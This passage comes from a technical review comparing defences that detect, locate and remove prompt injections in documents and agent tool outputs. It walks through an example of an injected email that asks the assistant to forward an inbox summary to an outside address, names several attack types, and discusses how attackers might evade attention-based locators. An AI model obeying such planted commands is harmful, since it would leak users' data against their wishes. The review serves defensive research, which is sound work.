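*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptLocate on much longer texts. The tests used six sets of tasks from LongBench, with prompts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens that included research papers, government reports and program code. DataSentinel flagged every clean document in all six sets.

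PromptLocate then deleted text from documents that contained no injection. Performance fell most in passage retrieval, where the model receives 30 Wikipedia paragraphs and a summary and has to identify the paragraph the summary describes. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.27, presumably because the right paragraph was often damaged or missing. Scores fell from 0.32 to 0.09 for questions about research papers and from 0.42 to 0.24 for code completion. On the other three sets, scores fell by between 0.05 and 0.13.

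With PromptLocate, attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time in any set, compared with 27% to 100% without a defence. But a program that deletes much of a document will often delete the injection too, so this result is weak evidence that PromptLocate located the injections.

With PromptLocate, a query took 761 seconds on average when there was no attack and 634 or 748 seconds under the two attacks tested, compared with about 10 seconds without a defence. Geng and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of segments PromptLocate has to classify. False alarms probably add most of the time on clean documents, since the search would end after one oracle call if the oracle cleared the whole text. When the oracle wrongly flags the text, PromptLocate keeps marking segments and searching again until the oracle clears the remainder.

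PISanitizer is a competing defence, but the failure is consistent with how Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel, using 500 short news texts. Jia and colleagues note that a stronger detector could replace DataSentinel as the oracle, but none of the detectors Geng and colleagues tested would be suitable. One made by Meta raised no false alarms but missed 50% to 99% of the injected documents, and another flagged every clean document, as DataSentinel did.

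Webpages cause similar problems. In the *WebSentinel* tests, DataSentinel flagged between 28.5% and 100% of clean pages, depending on the source. Wang and colleagues measured PromptLocate's intersection over union in whole page segments instead of tokens, and it averaged 0.17 across injected and clean pages. Some of the attacks added forms or changed pixels, which PromptLocate was not designed to find, but it reached only 0.35 even on commands planted in Reddit comments and GitLab issues.

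WebSentinel extracts eight kinds of page element and has GPT-4o check whether each one fits the page's purpose. It averaged 0.99, but Wang and colleagues chose the eight kinds to cover the five attacks in their test, so the score may not carry over to attacks that use other parts of a page.

### Comparing each sentence with the user's request

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, avoid detectors altogether. Their method, SONAR, uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model is an encoder with 184 million parameters, so it can't carry out instructions in the text it reads. For sentences *u* and *v*, it estimates the probability *p*ₑ that *u* supports *v* and the probability *p*_c that *u* contradicts *v*. SONAR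 combines them into an alignment score:

align(*u*, *v*) = *p*ₑ(*u*, *v*) − *p*_c(*u*, *v*)

For each sentence *S*ᵢ in the document and the user's request *I*, it computes two numbers:

*a*ᵢ = align(*I*, *S*ᵢ)  and  *c*ᵢ = *p*_c(*S*ᵢ, *I*)

A fact in the host text neither supports nor contradicts a request such as "Summarize this message", so both numbers should be near zero. An injected command should have a negative *a* and a high *c*. SONAR standardizes both by subtracting the document's average and dividing by its standard deviation, written Z below, and adds them:

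*q*ᵢ = Z(*c*ᵢ) + Z(−*a*ᵢ)

A sentence becomes a seed, the starting point for deletion, if its *q* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Because the comparison is within one document, a contradiction score of 0.20 can stand out in a manual where every other sentence scores 0.02. For the supplier's email, the numbers might be as follows:

| Sentence | *a* | *c* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
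| Order confirmation | 0.0 | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| Sum owed | 0.0 | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| "Pay by Friday" | −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| Forwarding request | −0.7 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Sign-off | 0.0 | 0.01 | −1.2 |

The threshold here is 3.0, so the forwarding request is the only seed. SONAR then adds an adjacent sentence to the suspects if its *a* is at least half a standard deviation below average, and repeats this until no more qualify. It also adds sentences that have a strong supporting link to a seed, directly or through one sentence in between. This is meant to catch filler such as "Here is my response:", which doesn't conflict with the user's request but is part of the attack.

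Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on 208 AlpacaFarm requests that came with a separate input text, and inserted commands to print "Hacked!" into that text. Across five models and four attacks, SONAR reduced the attacks' success rate from between 33% and 98% to at most 2.4%. It needed to spread from the seeds to do this well. When it deleted only the seeds, attacks that told the model to disregard its instructions succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

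They also compared SONAR with PromptLocate on BIPIA. The table shows attack success rates:

| BIPIA task | No defence | PromptLocate | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| Code | 83.0% | 59.5% | 15.0% |
| Question answering | 26.5% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| Summarizing news | 32.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |

The two methods did about equally well on OpenPromptInjection, with average attack success of at most 7% for PromptLocate and 9% for SONAR for any injected task. Datta and colleagues say that PromptLocate's oracle trained heavily on that benchmark's data, but Jia and colleagues say the training data differs in distribution from the benchmark. The two overlap somewhat, because DataSentinel's training texts come from Gigaword, the news collection that also supplies the benchmark's summarization task.

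SONAR always deletes something, because if no sentence reaches the threshold, it takes the one with the highest *q* as a seed. On clean AlpacaFarm inputs, this reduced the score for completing the user's task by 4.3 percentage points on average. The loss could be much larger if the deleted sentence contained the fact the user needed, such as the amount owed.

This fallback may also explain why Datta and colleagues got identical results across a wide range of seed thresholds. They attribute this to how clearly injected sentences stand out, but the AlpacaFarm inputs average only 2.2 sentences before an attack and 3.2 after the simplest one. Among three numbers, none can be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so no sentence in a three-sentence input can reach the threshold of 1.5. The fallback selects the top sentence anyway, so changing the threshold would make little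 difference.

Another rule turns any sentence into a seed if the model gives it at least a 50% probability of being an instruction. The rule applies no matter whom the sentence addresses, so it could delete the supplier's "Pay by Friday". When Datta and colleagues removed the rule, attack success rose by less than two percentage points, and the score for completing the user's task rose by three to six.

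Mistaken seeds could do more damage in long documents because SONAR's published algorithm deletes every sentence between the first seed and the last. If a webpage asked readers to subscribe in its second sentence and contained an injection in its fortieth, SONAR could delete all the text in between. The short AlpacaFarm inputs would rarely expose this problem. Their length also helps explain why SONAR takes only 0.04 seconds per clean input, though its running time grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

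SONAR has difficulty with source code because code doesn't divide into sentences, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes deletes too much of it. The comparison also depends on how specific the user's request is. A forwarding command conflicts with a request to summarize one message, but it might seem to fit if the clerk had asked the assistant to deal with whatever the message required.

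## Using attention to see which tokens the model obeys

A locator can also give the document to a language model and observe which tokens the model responds to. A command that fits the document and the user's request may still stand out this way, because the model obeys it. Using attention weights for this takes little extra computation, since the model already computes them when it processes the document.

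### Attention weights, heads and layers

Like the encoder in a tagger, a language model that writes text updates each token's list of numbers layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To update token *i*, a head gives each token *j* up to and including *i* a weight:

α(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

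The query *q*ᵢ and the key *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the head computes from the two tokens' representations, and the sum runs over every token *m* up to *i*. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head also computes a third list for each token, called its value, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds up the results. The layer uses this total to update token *i*'s representation.

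The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so that token's attention weights show where each head gets information for the prediction. LLaMA3-8B, which several studies use, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of tokens has 1,024 weights. *AttnTrace* averages these weights over all heads, layers and output tokens. But many heads have functions unrelated to following instructions, so other methods select or weight the heads.

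### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compares attention in clean and injected inputs. In certain heads, the last token of the prompt gives much of its attention to the user's instruction when the input is clean, but that attention moves to the injected instruction when the input contains one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. On LLaMA3-8B, attacks that succeeded more often left less attention on the user's instruction.

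To find the heads that show the effect, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. They then measured how much attention each head gave to the user's instruction and selected the heads for which

μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attacked + 4σ_attacked

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation over the sentences. A head with a mean of 0.60 on clean sentences and 0.30 on attacked ones would qualify if the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.04, because 0.52 is greater than 0.46. If the second standard deviation were 0.06, the right side would be 0.54 and the head would not qualify.

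For a new input, Attention Tracker averages the attention to the user's instruction across the selected heads and flags the input if this focus score is below a threshold. Because there is one score for the whole document, the method can detect an injection but can't mark the words that drew the attention away.

A long document can also lower the focus score without containing any injection, because the weights in a head add up to 1 and the document can draw attention away from the user's instruction. In the LongBench tests by Geng and colleagues, Attention Tracker caught every injection but also flagged every clean document.

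### Rennervate

Rennervate, the locator by Zhong and colleagues, has the backend model start to answer the user's request with the document in its prompt, and records the attention from each of the first 32 response tokens to each document token. LLaMA3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so this gives 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 numbers per document token, or about two million for the supplier's email.

A small classifier reduces these numbers to a verdict on each token. It first combines the 32 response tokens. Within each head, it gives response token *t* an importance *a*ₜ, with the importances adding up to 1, and computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation of the attention values *x*ₜ:

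μ = Σₜ *a*ₜ*x*ₜ  and  σ = √(Σₜ *a*ₜ(*x*ₜ − μ)²)

The standard deviation separates steady attention from bursts. Suppose a response has 32 tokens of equal importance. A document token that receives 0.1 from every response token has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of zero. One that receives 0.4 from eight response tokens and nothing from the other 24 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.17.

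A second pooling step combines the heads in a similar way, so the classifier can learn to rely on the informative ones. Two more blocks of the network then produce one score for "injected" and one for "clean". The whole classifier has 0.5 to 0.8 million parameters, depending on the backend model.

Next, a mean filter replaces each token's scores with the average over the five tokens centred on it. Suppose the "injected" score minus the "clean" score is 3, 2, −1, 4 and 2 for tokens 46 to 50 of the supplier's email. The average for token 48 is 2, so Rennervate marks it despite its own negative score. The filter also corrects isolated host tokens that were wrongly scored as injected. However, it blurs the edges of the injected span, so Rennervate may mark a host token next to the injection.

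Finally, Rennervate classifies the document as injected if the longest run of marked tokens is longer than five tokens. In the supplier's email, tokens 41 to 55 would form a run of 15.

Zhong and colleagues tested these choices on one backend model, Dolly. Removing the mean filter lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 8.9 percentage points on six datasets. On FIPI, accuracy was 81% with one response token, 93% with two and 98% with 16, so most of the signal appears early in the response. When a single pooling step replaced the original two, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 99.5% on FIPI but fell from 93.9% to 81.2% on one unfamiliar dataset, so a higher score on FIPI doesn't guarantee a better locator.

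### How well Rennervate detects injections

On FIPI's test set, Rennervate classified 97.9% to 99.6% of documents correctly, depending on the backend model. The five backends were ChatGLM-6B, Dolly-7B, Falcon-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. With LLaMA3, Rennervate reached 99.4%, compared with 83.2% for Attention Tracker and 95.1% for TaskTracker, a detector that uses other internal signals. But Rennervate was trained on 100,000 FIPI documents, while Zhong and colleagues ran the other two detectors in their official versions.

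These figures count documents, and Zhong and colleagues did not measure token precision or recall, so their evidence for accurate localization is indirect. After deletion, attacks almost never succeeded, and the remaining text was similar to the clean original.

Rennervate was also accurate on five combinations of language tasks that it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was at least 93% in 23 of the 25 pairings of a task combination with a backend model. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, with LLaMA3 when the user asked whether two sentences meant the same thing (the MRPC dataset) and the attacker asked for a sentiment judgement (SST2). Rennervate missed 35.3% of these injections, but at most 5.4% on the same documents with any other model. In the other pairing below 93%, which used Falcon, it flagged 21.5% of clean documents and missed 14.1% of injected ones.

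Rennervate did better on two gradient-optimized attacks that were also absent from its training. With LLaMA2 as the backend, its accuracy was between 92.5% and 100% against GCG and 100% against Neural Exec, which learns reusable text for triggering an injected command.

### PISanitizer

Rennervate needs labelled examples because a model also attends to legitimate text that it needs for the answer, such as the sum owed. PISanitizer, by Geng and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving the document to a surrogate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replacing the user's request with a command to follow any instructions in the document. The model needs those instructions for this task, but not most ordinary facts.

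The surrogate writes a single token, which the program discards, so the surrogate can't carry out the attacker's command. For each document token *k*, PISanitizer takes the attention *a* that it received from the output token in every layer *l* and head *h*. It averages over the *H* heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average:

*s*ₖ = maxₗ (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*)

Averaging over all layers as well would dilute a signal that is strong in only a few of them. When Geng and colleagues tested both versions on questions that draw on several documents, averaging over layers lowered the score on clean inputs from 0.59 to 0.55, while taking the maximum left it unchanged.

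The remaining steps turn these numbers into a span:

1. A Savitzky–Golay filter smooths the sequence by fitting a short curve to each group of neighbouring values, which preserves peaks better than a plain average does. Each group has nine tokens if the document is longer than 500 tokens, and five otherwise.
2. PISanitizer finds the peaks and discards those below 0.005.
3. It merges peaks that are fewer than 10 tokens apart into one group, which also covers the tokens around and between them.
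4. It deletes the group with the highest value of *s* if that value exceeds 0.01.
5. It runs the procedure again on the remaining text, up to five times in total, in case the document contains several injections.

In the supplier's email, "Forward" at token 45 might have a peak of 0.040 and the outside address at token 53 a peak of 0.025. These peaks are eight tokens apart, so PISanitizer would merge them and delete the whole request. But if "Pay" at token 37 had even a small peak of 0.006, it would join the group too, and PISanitizer would also delete the payment deadline.

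Grouping is still better than judging each token separately. When Geng and colleagues deleted every token above a fixed threshold, a low threshold damaged clean documents and a high one let up to 16% of attacks succeed. With grouping, 1% succeeded and clean documents kept their score.

The instruction given to the surrogate also affects the results. When the surrogate received the user's own request, the score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42 because the program deleted text needed for the answer. With no instruction, the score on clean documents was much higher, but 10% of naive attacks succeeded after deletion, compared with 3% to 4% for four versions of the instruction to obey.

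### Results on LongBench

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on the six LongBench task sets they also used for PromptLocate, using six attacks and placing injections at random positions. PISanitizer's token precision averaged 0.80 and its recall 0.90. It removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents that were thousands of tokens long.

F1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 on government reports but from 0.53 to 0.77 on program code. For a GCG attack on passage retrieval, recall was 0.98 but precision was only 0.52, so almost half of the deleted tokens were legitimate.

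With Llama-3.1-8B as the backend, PISanitizer reduced the success rate of every attack to at most 4%. Geng and colleagues also tested the combined attack on six other backends, including GPT-5, with the same surrogate. At most 2% of these attacks succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-5 resisted most of them but followed 68% of the injections in program code.

The effect of the 0.01 threshold depends on the length of the prompt. The weights in each layer add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so the average is 0.0001 in a 10,000-token prompt and 0.01 in a 100-token prompt. Despite the risk of deleting far too much from short documents, PISanitizer's scores on three sets of clean short inputs fell by 0.01 at most, perhaps because the surrogate gives much of its attention to tokens outside the document.

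### The attacker's dilemma

Geng and colleagues argue that PISanitizer puts the attacker in a dilemma. A stronger injection is more likely to control the backend model, but it should also draw more attention from the surrogate and so be easier to find. The argument has three premises:

- An effective injection is an instruction that the model follows.
- An instruction that the model follows draws high attention.
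- The surrogate reacts to the document as the backend does.

The first premise holds for the attacks in these tests but not for every attack. An attacker can plant a false claim that changes the answer without giving a command, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer would not find it.

Their own figures offer some support for the second premise. On program code, the attacks that succeeded more often against an undefended model were also the ones PISanitizer found more completely:

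| Attack on program code | Success without a defence | Share of injected tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 33% | 53% |
| Context-ignoring | 35% | 62% |
| Escape-character | 42% | 68% |
| Fake-completion | 62% | 74% |
| Combined | 73% | 88% |
| GCG | 82% | 94% |

The order is the same in both columns, as the dilemma predicts. On most of the other task sets, the relationship is weak or absent, partly because recall is high for nearly every attack. The stronger attacks also contain separators or suffixes, which may draw attention for reasons unrelated to the attack's strength.

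Rennervate's worst result is evidence against the premise that obeying a command automatically makes it visible to an attention-based locator. In the MRPC–SST2 test, 88.2% of the injections succeeded on an undefended LLaMA3, so 11.8% failed. Rennervate missed 35.3% of the injections. If Zhong and colleagues measured both rates on the same documents, at least 23.5% of the injections were effective and still went unflagged. After sanitization, 23.9% succeeded. The model followed these commands, but its attention didn't form a pattern that the classifier recognized. Better training might fix this.

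### Does attention show cause?

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a token affected the output. A head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a vector near zero changes little. Later layers can also cancel what a head contributes.

A low attention weight doesn't prove that a token had no effect, either, because information can reach the output through other tokens. In an early layer, attention could copy information from "Forward" and "inbox" to the full stop at the end of the forwarding request. In a later layer, the output token could attend to that full stop. The command would then shape the answer even though the output token paid little direct attention to its words.

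Geng and colleagues argue that a token can't influence the output if it receives no attention. That is true if no later token attends to the token in any layer. But PISanitizer measures only attention from the output token, so it can miss influence that passes through other tokens.

Researchers have debated for years whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes Jain and Wallace's finding that changing the attention weights in text classifiers often barely changed the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) partly supports them, arguing that attention patterns often prove to matter when researchers disable heads and observe the effect, even if other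 patterns could have produced a similar output.

The method of combining the weights also matters. Attention rollout and attention flow, two common methods, trace influence through the layers by adding up many possible paths. *RIFT* (2026) reports that their scores favour early tokens and predict causal influence far less well than a score based on the single path of least resistance. That score also comes from attention weights, so the weights do contain information about causal influence. Neither Rennervate nor PISanitizer traces paths through the layers.

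A locator can find attacks written without regard to the defence as long as attention correlates with obedience. Rennervate can use any consistent pattern, including unusually low attention in some heads. For the dilemma to hold, it must also be hard for an attacker to lower the attention on a command without weakening the command, and only attacks designed to do this can test whether it is.

### Does the surrogate react like the backend?

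Models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions with a supporting passage, and compared how the deletions affected different models. Every pair of models agreed less about which text mattered than about the answer. The median score for agreement about which text mattered was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Two closely related models, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, reached 0.826 for sentences.

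PISanitizer nevertheless protected seven backends with one small surrogate. Finding an explicit command may require less agreement between surrogate and backend than ranking all the evidence in a passage. If the surrogate obeys a command that the backend would ignore, PISanitizer deletes text that was harmless anyway. Disagreement is dangerous when only the backend obeys the command, such as an encoded instruction that a large model can decode but an 8-billion-parameter surrogate can't.

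Geng and colleagues' static tests provide little evidence about that case. The combined attack consists of plain phrases that work on many models, and Geng and colleagues optimized the GCG attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the surrogate. An attack optimized against a different backend would be a better test.

The surrogate and the backend also receive different prompts, even when they are the same model. An attacker could write a command that takes effect only when the prompt includes the user's request. The surrogate's prompt doesn't include that request, so the surrogate would not obey the command.

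### Telling wanted instructions from unwanted ones

Both an attacker's command and an instruction the user needs can draw high attention. PISanitizer can't distinguish them, and in tests on AgentDojo it sometimes deleted payment details that the agent needed. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by training a classifier with three classes. An input is misaligned if it contains an instruction meant to override the user's task, aligned if it contains one that supports the task, and non-instruction if it contains neither.

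AlignSentinel's classifier uses the attention from tokens in a tool output to tokens in the user's request. If the tool output is a 60-token email and the request has 10 tokens, there are 600 pairs, each with one weight per head. The simpler version averages the 600 lists of weights and classifies the result. The better version passes each list through a small network before averaging, so that a pattern in a few pairs is less likely to disappear. Both versions give the whole email one label, so they can detect an injected instruction but not locate it.

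Jia, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark covering eight areas, such as shopping and coding, with ten agents in each. They trained the classifier on eight agents per area and tested it on the other two. For injections in tool outputs, the better version wrongly flagged about 1% of the aligned and non-instruction inputs and missed 2% to 3% of the misaligned ones, averaged over the eight areas. In most of its other errors, it confused aligned inputs with non-instruction inputs, which does not harm security. On OpenPromptInjection, which it had not been trained on, it flagged up to 6% of clean inputs and missed up to 5% of injected ones.

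The benchmark's aligned and misaligned responses can differ sharply. In one example, a user asks for discount coupons for shoes. The aligned response lists coupons and suggests trying them at checkout, while the misaligned one proposes role-playing a resale scam. A planted request to pay the supplier's bill into a different account would be much harder to classify, because it fits the clerk's task as well as the genuine request does.

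### Attention Tracker in agents

An agent's tool outputs are often long and structured, unlike the short sentences that Attention Tracker uses to select its attention heads. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (October 2026) tested whether the method still works on such outputs. They first corrected an error in the original code that shifted or miscounted the tokens belonging to the instruction and the data.

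They then compared Attention Tracker with their own method, AttnDA. Attention Tracker selects some heads and gives them equal weight. AttnDA uses every head and weights it by how well its focus score separates the two kinds of input:

*w* ≈ (μ_attacked − μ_clean) / (σ²_attacked + σ²_clean)

The table shows how often each method ranked a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, averaged over five models. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

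| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, same kind of data | AttnDA, same kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool outputs) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

When trained on synthetic data, Attention Tracker did well on short prompts but almost no better than chance on AgentDojo. Selecting its attention heads with AgentDojo data barely helped. But AttnDA improved to 0.94 with that data, so the attention weights contained a usable signal.

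This is partly because some heads give more attention to the user's instruction, rather than less, when an attack is present. In the small model Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads did so when an AgentDojo tool output contained an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads, while AttnDA can use them. On the deepset prompts, nearly every head gave less attention to the instruction under attack, as expected.

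The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, and about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data. But the gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is large. AttnDA is harder to use in practice because it needed examples from AgentDojo itself. When trained on any of the other three test sets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo.

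These ranking scores don't depend on a threshold, so they don't directly show whether one threshold works everywhere, but no threshold can work where the ranking is close to chance. Other tests suggest that a fixed threshold fails even on easier data. Attention Tracker missed between 1% and 49% of the injections in tool outputs in Jia, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, depending on the area. With LLaMA3, it flagged 14% of clean documents and missed 19.5% of injected ones on FIPI, and it flagged everything on LongBench.

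PISanitizer did better in agents. It reduced attack success from 48% to 3% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 37% to 2% on InjecAgent with Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that it searches for a concentrated peak of attention within the document, and a long output obscures such a peak less than it obscures a general loss of attention to the user's request.

### What access each method needs

Companies that offer models only through an online interface usually don't reveal attention weights. An outside developer therefore can't apply most of these methods to such a model:

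| Method | Whose attention it reads | Examples it needs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | The backend's | 30 clean sentences and 30 attacked copies | One score per document |
| Rennervate | The backend's | 100,000 documents with token labels | A label for each token |
| PISanitizer | An open surrogate's | None for training | A span to delete |
| AlignSentinel | The backend's | Inputs labelled with three classes | One label per document |

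The company that runs the model could build any of these methods into its system. For developers without access to the model's internals, Zhong and colleagues suggest running Rennervate on a small open model such as ChatGLM-6B, which fits on one consumer graphics card. Rennervate would then depend on the same assumption as PISanitizer, that the substitute model reacts like the backend model.

Rennervate uses the attention from up to 32 response tokens, so the backend has already started to answer a possibly injected document before the check is complete. An agent could write a short command to send an email within those 32 tokens, and the application would have to hold the command until the check finished. PISanitizer finishes before the backend receives the document, and takes about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens.

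Reading attention can also take a lot of memory. Fast implementations don't store the full set of weights, so people usually switch to a slower implementation to get them. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. The number of stored weights grows with the square of the input's length, so long documents would need much more memory. Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the weights from the last token, and a program that computed just those would avoid most of the extra memory use.

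## Measuring a span's influence by removing it

Attention weights take little compute to read, but they can mislead about what caused an output. A more direct test is to remove a span from the document and measure how much less likely the output becomes. This drop is the span's counterfactual influence, the quantity used to define an injection by its effect.

### Three ways to score a segment

These methods usually score segments instead of single tokens, partly because a model can often follow a command with a word missing. Without "Forward", the supplier's injection would still mention a summary of the inbox and an outside address, so each word may seem unimportant when removed alone.

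Let *N* be the set of all *n* segments in a document, *s* the user's request and *y* the response the model gave. For any set of segments *R*, let *v*(*R*) be the probability of the same response when the document contains only those segments:

*v*(*R*) = P(*y* | *s* ‖ *R*)

Jia and colleagues adapted three methods from research on explaining models:

- Single-feature attribution shows the model one segment alone, so segment *i* scores *v*({*i*}).
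- Removal attribution, or leave-one-out, takes one segment away from the full document, so *i* scores *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).
- Shapley attribution adds the segments one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much *i* raises the probability when its turn comes.

The Shapley value can also be written as a sum over the sets *R* that don't contain *i*:

φᵢ = Σ_R [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*)]

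The fraction of factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in *R* come before *i*.

Suppose the attacker puts the forwarding request in the supplier's email twice. The email then has three segments: the host text H and the two copies, A and B. The probability that the assistant forwards the summary is 0 with neither copy, 0.90 with one copy alone, 0.84 with one copy and the host text, 0.96 with both copies without the host text, and 0.90 with the whole email.

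Removing either copy lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.84, because the other copy still works. Each copy has a removal score of 0.06 and looks almost harmless. The Shapley calculation gives a different result:

| Order in which segments are added | Change from H | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, A, B | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| H, B, A | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| A, H, B | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
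| A, B, H | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| B, H, A | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| B, A, H | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Each copy comes first in half of the orders, and whichever comes first gets most of the credit. The three averages add up to 0.90, the probability with the whole email. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure of leave-one-out in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent changes little because its clone can do the same work.

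Single-feature attribution would find both copies, since each scores 0.90 alone. But it fails if the attacker splits one command across A and B so that neither half works alone, because both halves then score zero. Removal and Shapley attribution still find the halves.

Shapley values are slow to compute. Three segments form eight sets, but 20 form more than a million, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Jia and colleagues reported that Shapley attribution took 14.3 seconds on documents of roughly 80 words, compared with 2.6 seconds for removal.

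### How well the scores locate injections

Jia and colleagues compared the three attribution methods with their own locator, PromptLocate, on the OpenPromptInjection benchmark. They used each method to score PromptLocate's segments, then marked either only the highest-scoring segment or every segment above a threshold. Across seven attacks, the attribution methods' ROUGE-L ranged from 0.21 to 0.78, well below PromptLocate's, even though they had access to the backend model's probabilities, which PromptLocate doesn't need. The attribution methods couldn't run on AgentDojo because the backend was GPT-4o, whose full probabilities aren't available.

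Marking a single segment misses most of an injection that spans several. On six of the seven attacks, this strategy had a recall of only 0.16 to 0.36. It also often marked the wrong segment, with a precision of 0.30 to 0.33 on the naive attack.

Shapley attribution had no consistent advantage. Single-feature attribution with a threshold was the best of the three methods on five of the seven attacks. The benchmark's standard attacks insert one injection per document, so there were probably few duplicates for Shapley values to correct for.

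The first of two reasons Jia and colleagues give for the poor results is that it is hard to choose a threshold that separates injected segments from clean ones. Response length may contribute to this, because a threshold that suits a short response can be too high for a long one. If a one-word response has a probability of 0.9, removing a segment can lower it by as much as 0.9. A 50-token response with a probability of 0.9 for each token has a total probability of about 0.005, so no segment's removal score can exceed that.

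The paper also says the team chose the threshold that gave the smallest similarity between the marked text and the true injection, which would be the worst choice. "Smallest" is probably a slip for "largest". If it isn't, the threshold versions can work better than the results show.

The second reason is that an injection can disrupt the user's task without the model obeying it. Suppose a user asks whether a message is spam, the injection asks for a grammar correction, and the model replies with a vague comment about the text. The scores then show which segments led to the comment, which may not be the injected ones. The benchmark still counts everything the attacker added as the correct answer, including commands that had no effect.

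Disobedience can't explain all of the errors. The combined attack and the optimized attack NeuralExec both averaged 0.50 on the attacker's task, but the attribution methods reached a ROUGE-L of 0.68 to 0.78 on NeuralExec and only 0.40 to 0.48 on the combined attack.

### Useful text is influential too

Even perfect influence scores would not be enough to identify an injection, because facts the user needs, such as the amount owed, also score highly. As Geng and colleagues point out, a sanitizer that deleted the most influential text would damage ordinary documents.

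One option is to look for influential text only after a detector has flagged the document. Geng and colleagues tested this with AttnTrace, which scores each passage by the attention it receives from the model's output. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, because most of the others are noise.

Duplicates cause a problem here too. If *m* tokens have identical keys, an attention head gives them equal weights, so none can receive more than 1/*m* of the head's attention. AttnTrace therefore scores many random subsets of the passages and averages the results. Some subsets contain only one copy of an injection, so attention to it isn't split with other copies.

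On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several documents, AttnTrace found malicious passages with precision and recall of 0.95. The older method from *TracLLM* (2025), which combines single-feature, removal and Shapley scores, reached 0.80 on both. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

These tests assume that someone already knows the output is malicious. That is realistic for an investigator who has discovered that the assistant forwarded the inbox summary and wants to know why. A sanitizer doesn't have this information, so in the combined system it depends on the detector. Geng and colleagues' results on HotpotQA show the consequences:

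| Detector used before AttnTrace | Clean documents flagged | Injections missed | Task score without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 0.59 | 66% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 5% |
| Attention Tracker | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 87% | 0.59 | 56% |

DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every document, so AttnTrace also removed text from the clean ones, and the task score fell by about a third. PromptGuard, Meta's detector, caused no such drop but missed most attacks. AttnTrace could find influential passages in all these cases, but it couldn't correct the detectors' mistakes.

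### CausalArmor

CausalArmor, published by Kim and colleagues in February 2026, compares each tool result with the user's request only before privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code, and not before searching or reading. It doesn't use a separate detector.

The program builds several versions of the agent's input: the full input, one without the user's request, and, for each tool result, one without that result. A smaller proxy model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the log probability of the proposed action given each version, all in one batch. The program therefore doesn't need access to the probabilities from the agent's own model.

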